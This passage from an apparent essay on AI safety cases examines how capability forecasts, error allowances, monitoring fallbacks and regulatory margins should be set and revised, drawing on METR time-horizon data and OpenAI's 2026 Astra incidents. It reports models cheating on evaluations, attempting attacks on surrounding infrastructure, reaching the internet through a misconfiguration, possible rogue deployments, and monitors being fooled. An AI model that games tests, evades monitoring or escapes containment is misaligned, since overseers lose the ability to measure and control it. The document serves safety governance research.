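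Even one past error gives a rough minimum for the allowance. Over the nine months to January 2026, the long-run trend implied 2.5-fold growth, while METR estimated sixfold growth, a gap of about 1.3 doublings. If the cause was a wrong growth rate, the error builds up steadily, and a six-month forecast would have missed by about 0.8 doublings. Extending the long-run trend six months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives 4.9 hours, so a forecaster should have allowed for at least 8.8 hours. How much to enlarge an allowance after a new miss is a separate question for when the developer revises the case.

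A developer can't learn much from past errors about things that have not happened yet. The reactor guide limits its own use for this reason. If a steel's composition falls outside the range of the data, the operator has to submit new data to justify the projection. The AI equivalent is a substantially new training method, but nobody would have any data to submit. I think the developer should stop using the old allowance at that point, and should put a separate probability on such a method being introduced.

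### Margins in rules for AI

The best-developed legal text on error allowances for AI is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, a developer has to define measurable levels of risk based on what its model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

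The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of uncertainty in three areas:

- the sources of risk, for example because models improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example because evaluators failed to bring out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments were inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, for example because somebody gets round them or turns them off.

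This covers most of the errors in the table above, and the mention of past accuracy in effect requires developers to learn from old forecasts. Measure 4.1 doesn't mention reaction time, but Measure 4.2 partly makes up for this by requiring a developer to act when it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable.

The measure sets no number for the margin, so a developer could leave half a doubling, call it appropriate, and be hard to contradict. The main protection is that the developer must give the European AI Office details of the margin and its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, which gives the office a chance to object. A number would have been hard to choose because so few forecast errors have been recorded. But a regulator could take a middle course, modeled on the reactor rule, by setting the formula and a default standard deviation and letting companies with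 better data use a smaller one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, instead specified how often to test. The 2023 version required new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods), and at least every three months. A 2024 revision kept the fourfold threshold but extended the maximum interval to six months. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around risk reports and published safety roadmaps.

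Longer testing intervals delay the reaction to new results, so they use up more of the allowance. At an 89-day doubling time, a model's horizon doubles in about three months and quadruples in about six. Testing every six months instead of every three therefore uses up about one more doubling, unless something else prompts a test first.

It also matters whether the company can afford to stop when a test goes badly. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic's March 2025 policy still committed the company to pausing if it lacked the required safeguards, but dropped an earlier promise to plan its finances for a pause. The 2026 rewrite weakened the commitment to pause as well.

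### What the allowance leaves over

Even a well-set allowance leaves the two risks from the earlier example: a 2.5% chance of exceeding the bound if the trend continues, and an independent 10% chance of a trend break that takes models past the limit. The forecast then fails with probability

1 − (0.975 × 0.90) = 12.25%

A larger allowance does little about this. Widening the bound to cut its chance of failure from 2.5% to 0.5% lowers the total only to about 10.5%, because nearly all of the total comes from the chance of a trend break.

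A fallback helps more. If it works 90% of the time when the forecast fails, the chance of being left unprotected is 12.25% × 10%, or about 1.2%. Raising its reliability to 95% would halve that to about 0.6%. For a developer that has to choose, improving the fallback is nearly always better than refining the upper bound.

The 1.2% estimate depends on the fallback working equally well however the forecast fails, which seems unlikely. A training method that breaks the trend might also produce a model that can get past the monitoring. If the fallback works only half the time after a trend break, the unprotected share rises to about 5%. Most of the remaining doubt is then about whether one event could cause both the forecast and the fallback to fail.

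"Works 90% of the time" can also refer to a single attempt or to a whole period. A 90% chance of stopping a model might be adequate if it tries only once. If it can make ten independent attempts, the chance of stopping all of them is only 35%. Collman and colleagues make a similar point about cybersecurity, where covering 99% of the possible attacks may achieve very little against an opponent who looks for the other 1%. The developer's 90% therefore has to be the chance of stopping every attempt over the whole period in which a model might try.

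The cumulative risk also grows each time the developer renews the case. If each six-month case has the same 12.25% chance of a failed forecast, the chance that at least one of four consecutive forecasts fails is about 41%. The chance of being unprotected at least once in those two years is nearly 5%.

A model past the limit may do no harm, so being unprotected does not always lead to a catastrophe. But the calculation assumes that the limit of 20 hours is correct. To include doubt about the limit, a developer has to estimate how confident it is in the whole argument.

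### Confidence in the whole case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assess how much confidence to place in an argument that a model cannot help with cyber-attacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. People using the method first build a positive case, in which the evidence supports the conclusion through valid steps. They then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and finally decide whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

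Only after this do they put numbers on the argument. For each claim at the bottom of the tree, somebody estimates the probability that it is true given the evidence. They also estimate the probability of each side-claim, an assumption that connects a piece of evidence to a claim or several claims to a conclusion. There are two simple ways to combine them:

product: P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

sum of doubts: P ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)]

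The product is correct if the claims are independent. The sum of doubts gives a minimum that holds however the claims are related.

Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small part of the case, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of cyber-attack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer would have one day to notice the attack, five to revise the safety case, and one to take the model offline. The argument has seven components, including side-claims. With plausible-looking example values, multiplying the components' probabilities gave a confidence of 20%, and subtracting their summed doubts from 100% gave a figure below zero. To reach 95% overall, each component needed a probability of about 99.3%.

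They thought it would be very hard to reach 99.3% for any claim about the future. One such claim was that executives would take the model offline, at great cost to the company, when the emergency protocol required it. A successful drill is some evidence for this, but people may behave differently under pressure.

METR's argument has five claims. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each, their confidence that all five are true should be 77% if the claims are independent, and at least 75% even if they aren't. To be 95% confident in all five together, the reviewer needs to be about 99% confident in each. Few people would be that confident that the trend will hold, or that a model with a 20-hour time horizon can't replicate on its own.

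### Where the probabilities come from

In the Delphi method, human experts revise their forecasts after seeing those of others. Barrett and colleagues imitated this with language models in place of the experts. They asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing one of 40 roles such as an economist or a policy analyst, to estimate a probability. They then showed the copies a summary of the answers and asked again, for up to five rounds or until the estimates roughly agreed.

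They tested the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Its probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than the site's human forecasts did. They then applied it to eight defeaters in the cyber-attack case. Seven got probabilities between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, the possibility that models scheme and get round fine-tuning, got 19%.

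Ten repetitions gave nearly the same results. Barrett and colleagues count this as an advantage over human experts, but copies of one model share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Seven quite different doubts also all got estimates of around two thirds, which is suspicious. Some were worded so loosely that it isn't clear what would make them false, for example that cyber risks "may outpace monitoring". I wouldn't rely on this procedure for the probability of a trend break, though it might be an easy way to find claims that people should examine more closely.

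In this arithmetic, each additional claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, so an author who lists twenty assumptions gets a worse score than one who lists five and forgets the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to correct for this by adjusting the result by hand, but that makes it easier to reach whatever number the author wanted. They advise against taking the absolute figures seriously and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument. Practitioners are more sceptical. Another group interviewed 19 of them about how they gain confidence in safety cases, and 13 had a negative view of numerical methods while one had a positive view.

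The totals fall so quickly because every claim has to be true. An argument is much more likely to hold if it can succeed in more than one way. The fallback cut the chance of failure from 12.25% to 1.2% because the developer is protected if either the forecast holds or the fallback works. Barrett and colleagues note that separate lines of evidence can raise confidence in a similar way, provided they rely on different mechanisms. A closed test in which agents try and fail to acquire computing power would probably qualify, but a second trend line through the same benchmark scores wouldn't.

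### Is high assurance out of reach?

The figures so far fall well short of what other industries expect when many lives are at stake. Suppose a regulator wanted the chance of being unprotected to be below one in a thousand for each six-month case. With a 12.25% chance that the forecast fails, the fallback could fail at most 0.8% of the time. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the developer would need to run about 370 realistic trials without a failure. The trials would also have to use a model stronger than the forecast allows for, and by assumption no such model exists yet.

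Other parts of the case are no easier. For a very capable model, the developer would have to show that it can protect the weights from the best-equipped governments. It would also need strong evidence that the model isn't scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing other aims), which good behaviour in tests hardly provides. It's hard to see how anyone could be 99% confident in either claim within a few years.

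In a series published by the research institute MIRI, Collman and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of five AI companies, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or set out a process for estimating the total. They suspect the companies left this out because an honest estimate would show that the risk is unacceptable, which would alarm investors and governments. If so, a safety case that falls well short of high assurance is a reason to stop, and calling it a safety case may mislead people.

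Barrett and colleagues agree that reliable numbers are very difficult to get, but still recommend the exercise because it produces better safety cases. Looking for defeaters can turn up faults that a safety case's writers would have missed, whether or not anyone believes the final percentage. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system could have launched by accident. The reviewers found this partly because they did not share the writers' wish to show that the system was safe.

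Rough numbers can also support some decisions, such as where to assign engineers, even when the developer is very unsure of the total risk. The 10% chance of a trend break was an assumption, and the true figure might be 5% or 20%. But for any chance above about 1.5%, raising the fallback's reliability from 90% to 95% reduces the total risk more than tightening the upper bound from 2.5% to 0.5%, if the fallback works equally well whether or not the trend breaks.

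The two positions overlap, since Collman and colleagues also want companies to "put a number on your uncertainty, even if that number is itself a guess". They differ mainly over how companies will use the number. A company that publishes a 1.2% chance of being unprotected might use the figure to find its weakest safeguard, or might treat it as permission to continue because it sounds small.

I think the modest case is worth making, as long as its result can also go against the developer. It can help the developer choose between safeguards, but it gives much weaker support for the decision to go ahead, because that decision depends on the absolute level of risk, where the numbers are least reliable. Before doing the calculation, the developer should therefore state how much remaining risk it would accept, since otherwise it could accept a result of 5% as easily as one of 1.2%.

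## Checking the forecast and revising the case

In November 2025, METR's worst case for OpenAI's models was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR had measured three newer OpenAI models by then, and none reached half of that. The table also shows two Anthropic models, which the forecast did not cover.

| Model | Developer | Date METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
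| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4 February | about 5.9 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 20 February | about 5.8 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 10 April | about 5.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 20 February | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 8 May | at least 16 hours |

The OpenAI results are close to the trend. In five months, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to 4.4 hours if horizons double every seven months, and to 6.4 hours if they double every four. The value for GPT-5.4 is the least certain. In a news item labelled as AI-generated, Smith reports METR's preliminary result as 5.7 hours if attempts to game the test count as failures, and 13 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is only 25 minutes below the worst case.

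METR also moved to a larger set of tasks in January, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. If the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by as much, the equivalent worst case would be about 21 hours, above the safety case's 20-hour limit. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the calculation that keeps the fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and a 20% reduction would bring the worst case back to about 17 hours. The safety case might therefore have failed in January and recovered in March without any change in OpenAI's models.

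The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 changed in a similar way. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, according to Aigazine. That first estimate was above the worst case for OpenAI's models, but the corrected one is below it.

Claude Mythos Preview probably exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes, though its interval of 8.5 to 55 hours includes lower values. This doesn't count against METR, which had forecast only OpenAI's progress. But the same argument about Anthropic's models would have failed from the start. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of nearly 5 hours, and scaling the worst case up in proportion gives about 24 hours.

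Some of the forecast remains unchecked even for OpenAI, because METR meant it to cover unreleased models as well, and no horizons have been published for those. METR had also not published a horizon for GPT-5.5 by August 2026.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. These findings are broadly compatible with METR's November view that rogue replication was unlikely, but they are less reassuring than a judgement of "very low" risk. METR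 also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### When the test stops giving an answer

A time horizon is hard to measure once a model passes nearly every task in the test. A model that passes every task could have a horizon of 40 hours or 400. If it fails only a few tasks, the estimate depends heavily on those few. METR's larger suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest.

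Cheating by models makes this worse. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its usual setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
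| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The lowest and highest estimates are about 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. If a developer had forecast that this model would stay below 20 hours, the forecast would appear correct under the first estimate and wrong under the other two.

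Each of the three ways to treat cheating has a drawback. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can make the estimated horizon too low. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding flaws in a test is a relevant skill for a model that might attack computer systems. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, where it needed data most.

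METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That conclusion may be reasonable, but it can't be used to check a forecast made by extending the same trend. If progress had sped up in a way the tests did not measure, anyone relying on the trend would still have reached the same conclusion.

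A forecast therefore needs a rule for inconclusive results. One option is to count it as successful if the whole measurement interval lies below the limit, failed if the whole interval lies above it, and undetermined otherwise. With a 20-hour limit, the result for Claude Mythos Preview would be undetermined. The developer should treat an undetermined result like a trigger and stop or re-examine the case, because it no longer has evidence of inability. Otherwise the developer would benefit from letting its tests become too easy.

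Before the results arrive, the developer needs to decide which version of the test counts, how to score cheating, and what will replace the test if it saturates. Running the old and new tests on the same models helps carry the forecast over to the new test. The developer also has to make sure somebody will take the measurement. A time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to cover every model or to publish promptly.

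### Bad luck or a bad method

Even when a result clearly exceeds the bound, the forecasting method may be sound. Suppose a developer has made 20 independent forecasts, each with a 97.5% upper bound. The chance that a sound method misses at least once is

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40%

One miss in 20 is therefore unremarkable. The chance of three or more is 1.3%, so three misses would be a strong sign that the method is flawed.

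Forecasts about a single trend are not independent, though. Suppose the 20 forecasts fall into four groups of five, and all the forecasts in a group succeed or fail together. The chance of three or more misses rises to nearly 10%, because a single failed group produces five misses. Similarly, 20 successes provide only as much evidence as four independent ones.

With few forecasts, a reviewer's earlier confidence in the method matters more. Suppose the reviewer thought it 90% likely to be sound, and thought a broken method would miss half the time. After one miss,

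P(sound) = (0.90 × 0.025) ÷ (0.90 × 0.025 + 0.10 × 0.50) = 31%

A second independent miss would lower this probability to about 2%. One success would have raised it only from 90% to about 95%, so the success of METR's bound should change a reviewer's opinion very little. After one miss, five successes in a row would bring the probability back above 90%, which would take two and a half years at two forecasts a year.

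The 31% depends on how often the reviewer expects a broken method to miss. If it would miss only one time in ten, a single miss lowers the probability to 69%. A slightly overconfident method is much harder to detect than a terrible one, and counting misses across so few forecasts may never reveal it.

It helps to record where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution. If the forecasting method is sound, about one outcome in five should land above the 80th percentile. Assuming outcomes are independent, three in a row would land there less than 1% of the time, so such a run would be a warning even if every bound held.

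The forecaster will usually have an explanation for a miss, and the explanation can be checked too. If a new training method was responsible, other models trained with it should also have beaten their forecasts, while models trained the old way should not have. An explanation that has no such testable consequences could be used to excuse any miss.

### Checking after every forecast

Reviewers will want to check the record each time a result arrives, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a number of observations chosen in advance. If reviewers repeat a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm after every result and stop at the first alarm, the overall chance of a false alarm is higher than 5%.

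Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. One version keeps a running score that compares a broken method with a sound one. With the figures above, the score starts at 1 and changes after each forecast:

- after a miss, multiply by 0.50 ÷ 0.025 = 20
- after a success, multiply by 0.50 ÷ 0.975 = 0.51

If the reviewer raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, a sound method has at most a 5% chance of ever causing one, no matter how often the reviewer checks the score. A miss on the first forecast would be enough to cause an alarm.

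The weakness of this score is that past successes make it slower to respond when a method starts failing. After ten successes the score is about 0.001, and it then takes four misses in a row to reach 20. This is a problem for AI forecasts because the main worry is that a method that worked for years will stop working when training changes.

A common remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Any miss then raises an alarm, however good the earlier record was. The reviewer gives up the 5% guarantee, but a sound method still causes a false alarm only about once in 40 forecasts, or once in 20 years at two forecasts a year. That rate seems acceptable for an alarm that leads to re-examining a safety case.

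The reviewer could add a second alarm level at 100, which a second miss would reach if it came within the next three forecasts. The developer would have to review the case after the first alarm and stop using the forecasting method after the second.

### How bank regulators respond to misses

Banks already work under a system like this. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced it in 1996. Each day a bank forecasts a trading loss that it expects to exceed only 1% of the time. Supervisors compare these forecasts with the results over 250 trading days, about a year. If the bank's method is sound, its losses should exceed the forecast on two or three of those days.

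The bank must hold capital, a cushion against losses, equal to its own risk estimate times a multiplier that rises with the number of misses.

| Zone | Misses in 250 days | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier in the current standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
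| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The bands are based on how likely a sound method is to miss that often by chance. If misses are independent, a sound method has five or more in about 11% of years, so supervisors can consider the bank's explanation before raising the multiplier. The bank still has to show that its method is sound. Ten or more misses would happen by chance about once in 4,000 years, so the increase is then close to automatic.

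Many poor methods still pass the test. Even with 250 forecasts a year, a bank whose losses exceed its forecast on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, stays in the green zone in 44% of years.

An AI developer that makes only two forecasts a year can't use the bands, but it can still decide in advance what happens when a forecast misses, so that nobody has to negotiate the penalty while a valuable training run is waiting. The same burden of proof could also apply. A developer that blames a miss on bad luck should have to support that claim, and should operate under the stricter terms until it does.

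The consequences of a wrong forecast should probably be harsher for developers than for banks. A bank that underestimates a day's losses can usually cover them from its capital and try again the next day, but a developer may not get another attempt if its forecast about a catastrophic ability was wrong and the fallback also failed.

### Which revision, and when

A failed forecast doesn't always mean that the developer has to abandon the case. The response depends on what the check found.

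| Finding | Revision | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in scoring or calculation | Correct the number, and every number that depends on it | At once if the correction shortens the time to the limit, otherwise after an outside check |
| A miss, or several outcomes close to the bound | Widen the error allowance | Before anyone relies on the next forecast |
| Faster progress than expected, or slower measurement | Shorten the validity period | When the new rate becomes credible |
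| Too little room left below the limit | Add safeguards | Before the activity continues |
| The limit passed or not ruled out, and no tested fallback | Withdraw the case and stop | Immediately |

Correcting a number is the easiest revision to make and the easiest to misuse. It is the right response to a calculation mistake, such as METR's regularisation error, but it is not enough when the forecast simply turned out to be wrong.

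The allowance should grow enough to reflect the new error. Suppose a developer's first four forecasts had errors of 0.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 doublings, where a positive error means the outcome was higher than forecast. If errors are normally distributed, a 97.5% allowance based on these is about 1.15 doublings. If the fifth outcome is then 1.3 doublings above its forecast, the allowance based on all five errors rises to about 2.15 doublings, partly because the average error is higher and partly because the errors are more spread out.

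For a 20-hour limit, this lowers the highest acceptable median forecast from about 9 hours to 4.5. A developer whose best model already had a 6-hour horizon could no longer make the case. A single miss justifies so large a change because the earlier allowance rested on only four forecasts, and the fifth showed that it was too small.

A shorter validity period reduces errors that come from the growth rate, since they have less time to build up, but not errors in the starting point. METR's measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have been too low by about 1.1 doublings, and that error would have been just as large in a forecast for the following week.

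New safeguards count only once they have passed their tests, so the affected work has to wait until then.

It is often best to pause before choosing a revision. Finding the cause of a surprising result can take weeks, and a model line with an 89-day doubling time improves by about 12% in two weeks. A short pause is also easier to reverse than a theft of model weights or an attack on another company.

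### OpenAI's revisions in 2026

OpenAI had to make several of these revisions within a few months. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

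OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. Without waiting for confirmation, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and required monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent, including in training. "Cannot rule out" is the right standard for an inability argument, because such an argument requires evidence that the ability is absent.

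Software time horizons had stayed within METR's bound for OpenAI, but this successful forecast covered little because METR's assessment had excluded misuse. In February, OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. If it had then written a six-month case that none of its models would reach Critical, the case would have expired just as evidence against it emerged.

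OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to a separate cause, the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra was not involved. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI also stopped models in its research clusters from running if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company then examined the workloads one by one, and a significant number were still waiting on 18 August.

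OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Four days later it announced that Astra did meet the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same designation, OpenAI's first at this level. By then the company was relying on safeguards, so the finding did not by itself require another stop.

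The evidence for the finding included a saturated test, ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it again built working attacks. Running new tests like these is a good way to deal with an undetermined result, although here they confirmed the danger.

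The revision to OpenAI's containment was harder. Before the Hugging Face attack, the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its main reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them everywhere they were needed, and a wider error allowance would not have fixed that.

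OpenAI's first response relied partly on stronger isolation, but isolation soon failed again. On 20 September, a configuration error in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, let a model reach the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese outlet ITHome, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

According to ITHome's summary, OpenAI described a broader change in November, after concluding from the Hugging Face attack that it could not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now combines sandboxes, virtual machines and network boundaries with alignment training, monitoring and safeguards that block dangerous actions. It also built a "Control Room", which, within 35 seconds of an order, can stop a research workload from producing more output.

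How much the extra layers help depends on whether they can fail together. If three independent barriers each fail 10% of the time, all three will fail together 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance of a flaw that defeats all three, the chance that they all fail rises to about 2.1%. Sandboxes and virtual machines might well share a flaw. Monitoring works differently, but a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thought this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

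The 35-second stop shortens only the last part of the delay, because OpenAI's monitoring system can still take about an hour to raise an alert and check it.

### When the forecast was too pessimistic

Some forecasts will be too high, and developers should correct those as well. Results that repeatedly fall below the median are better evidence of this than a result far below an upper bound. With a sound method, five results in a row would fall below the median about 3% of the time. A 97.5% bound is supposed to be well above most outcomes, so METR's forecast wasn't necessarily too high just because its worst case was more than twice the highest OpenAI value.

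An unnecessary pause doesn't prove that the forecast was too pessimistic. If a developer pauses whenever the chance of a dangerous ability exceeds 10%, up to nine in ten of its pauses could be unnecessary even if the rule is working as intended.

Caution has drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If staff see many false alarms, they may start to ignore the real ones.

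A developer has most reason to loosen a limit just after a model has passed it. Suppose the limit is 20 hours, a model reaches 25, and the developer then argues that 40 would be safe. The developer could be right. METR found in early 2026 that agents were completing some software projects that take people days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify, but were still much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. This suggests that a long horizon on easily verified tasks may be less dangerous than METR had allowed for. But the developer could have made that argument before the model passed 20 hours, when nobody knew who would benefit from it.

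A few restrictions would make this kind of loosening harder to abuse. The old limit could stay in force until the current case expires, so that the developer can't save a failed case by raising the limit. The developer could also name in advance the results that would justify a higher limit, and ask for evidence other than the absence of an accident. Six months without a catastrophe would be likely under most estimates of the risk, including some that are far too high to accept.

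Good behaviour in tests needs similar care. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model would try to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI counts this as progress in alignment, and it may be right. But in June, before those results, METR had written that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Astra's result fits both explanations, so on its own it's weak grounds for relaxing containment.

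Who approves the change also matters. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Those leaders also bear the consequences of a long pause. In August, with its largest run still on hold, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework itself. It said the revision would extend its safeguards. But a company that can rewrite its limits while a model is close to them needs someone outside the company to compare the old and new versions.

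## What has to be documented

An outsider can compare a company's old and new limits, or its old and new forecasts, only if somebody kept both versions and wrote down why they changed. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025), which helps companies show they comply with the AI Act, has detailed rules on this. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

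*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out these duties in the same chapter as the safety-margin rule. A signatory has to keep two main documents: a Framework, which describes how it assesses and manages severe risks across all its models, and a Model Report, which explains why the risks of a particular model are acceptable. According to the Code, following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of complying with the law.

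### Predicting the next risk tier

Measure 1.1 requires a developer to include in its Framework a forecast, for each major risk, of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must justify it, including the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The forecast is about when the developer will have such a model, which can be before it releases one.

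A date range without a probability would be acceptable under the Code, but it is much less useful than one with a probability. "Between 2027 and 2029" could express 50% confidence or 99%, so nobody could score it properly afterwards.

METR's November 2025 assessment projected how capable models would be on a given date, whereas the Code asks when they will reach a given capability. A developer with a full probability distribution for one can work out the other:

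P(tier passed by date *t*) = P(best model so far is above the tier on date *t*)

Suppose the next tier is a time horizon of 8 hours. In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 1.6 doublings short of that. OpenAI's models would reach it in just over six months if their time horizon doubled every four months, and in 11 months if it doubled every seven. The developer might have written "between late May and mid-October 2026, with 60% confidence", and listed what could make the date earlier.

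That calculation needs a measurable tier, and published tiers vary a lot in how measurable they are. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that have to write a Framework, though METR does not present it as a recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026, is the public summary of a real Framework.

| Source | Risk | What a model must do to reach the tier | What a forecaster could measure |
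|---|---|---|---|
| METR's template | Cyber-attack | solve half of the challenges that take a median expert eight hours | success on timed challenges |
| OpenAI, tier 3 | Cyber-attack | find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | working attacks, but "many" has no number |
| OpenAI, tier 2 | Loss of control | have an impact "broadly equivalent to an expert human", and reliably evade detection | partly a matter of judgement |
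| OpenAI | Harmful manipulation | no tier defined yet | nothing |

The template also has a tier for AI research. In the August version, METR (2025) sets it at completing half of realistic machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or at making researchers more than twice as fast. A test could settle a disagreement between forecasters about when models would reach this tier. It might not settle one about OpenAI's tier for loss of control, because forecasters could agree about everything a model did and still disagree about whether it had reached that tier.

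OpenAI's public framework gives no dates for any tier, so outsiders cannot check any estimates OpenAI has made. The full Framework may include estimates, because signatories send it to the European AI Office and can leave sensitive material out of the public summary.

If OpenAI had forecast when a model would reach its third cyber-attack tier, that forecast would have been tested quickly. The tier closely matches the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and on 1 September, about three months after publishing the tiers, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level. The May document has no higher cyber tier. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would have to define a fourth before it could forecast when a model would reach it. OpenAI would also have to define its first tier for harmful manipulation, a risk that every signatory has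 to assess.

### Reviews and version numbers

Whenever a signatory updates its Framework, Measure 1.3 requires a changelog that gives the version number, the date, and how and why the document changed. The signatory also has to review the Framework every 12 months after it puts a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that it isn't following the Framework or that the Framework is no longer adequate. The Code's examples of such grounds include a serious incident, a near miss, and a material change in what a model can do or tends to do.

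The review has to consider how the company expects to develop, release and use its models over the next 12 months. With a doubling time of four months, time horizons would grow eightfold before the next scheduled review, so reviews triggered before then matter more than the annual ones. The Code's examples of a material change don't include a missed timeline estimate, though a model that reached a tier a year early would presumably qualify. Naming a missed estimate as grounds for a review would be simpler, because nobody would have to argue about whether the change was material.

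The Code also requires signatories to make their best efforts to gather information for these estimates after a model is on the market. It doesn't explicitly require them to score their old estimates. The AI Office could do this itself, since signatories must send it each updated Framework within five business days, so it will eventually have a series of dated predictions from each company.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that periodic updates are common in company policies. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A forecast written in March 2026 could refer to a threshold whose wording had changed by May, so the record should name the policy version in force on the date of the forecast.

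### What goes into a Model Report

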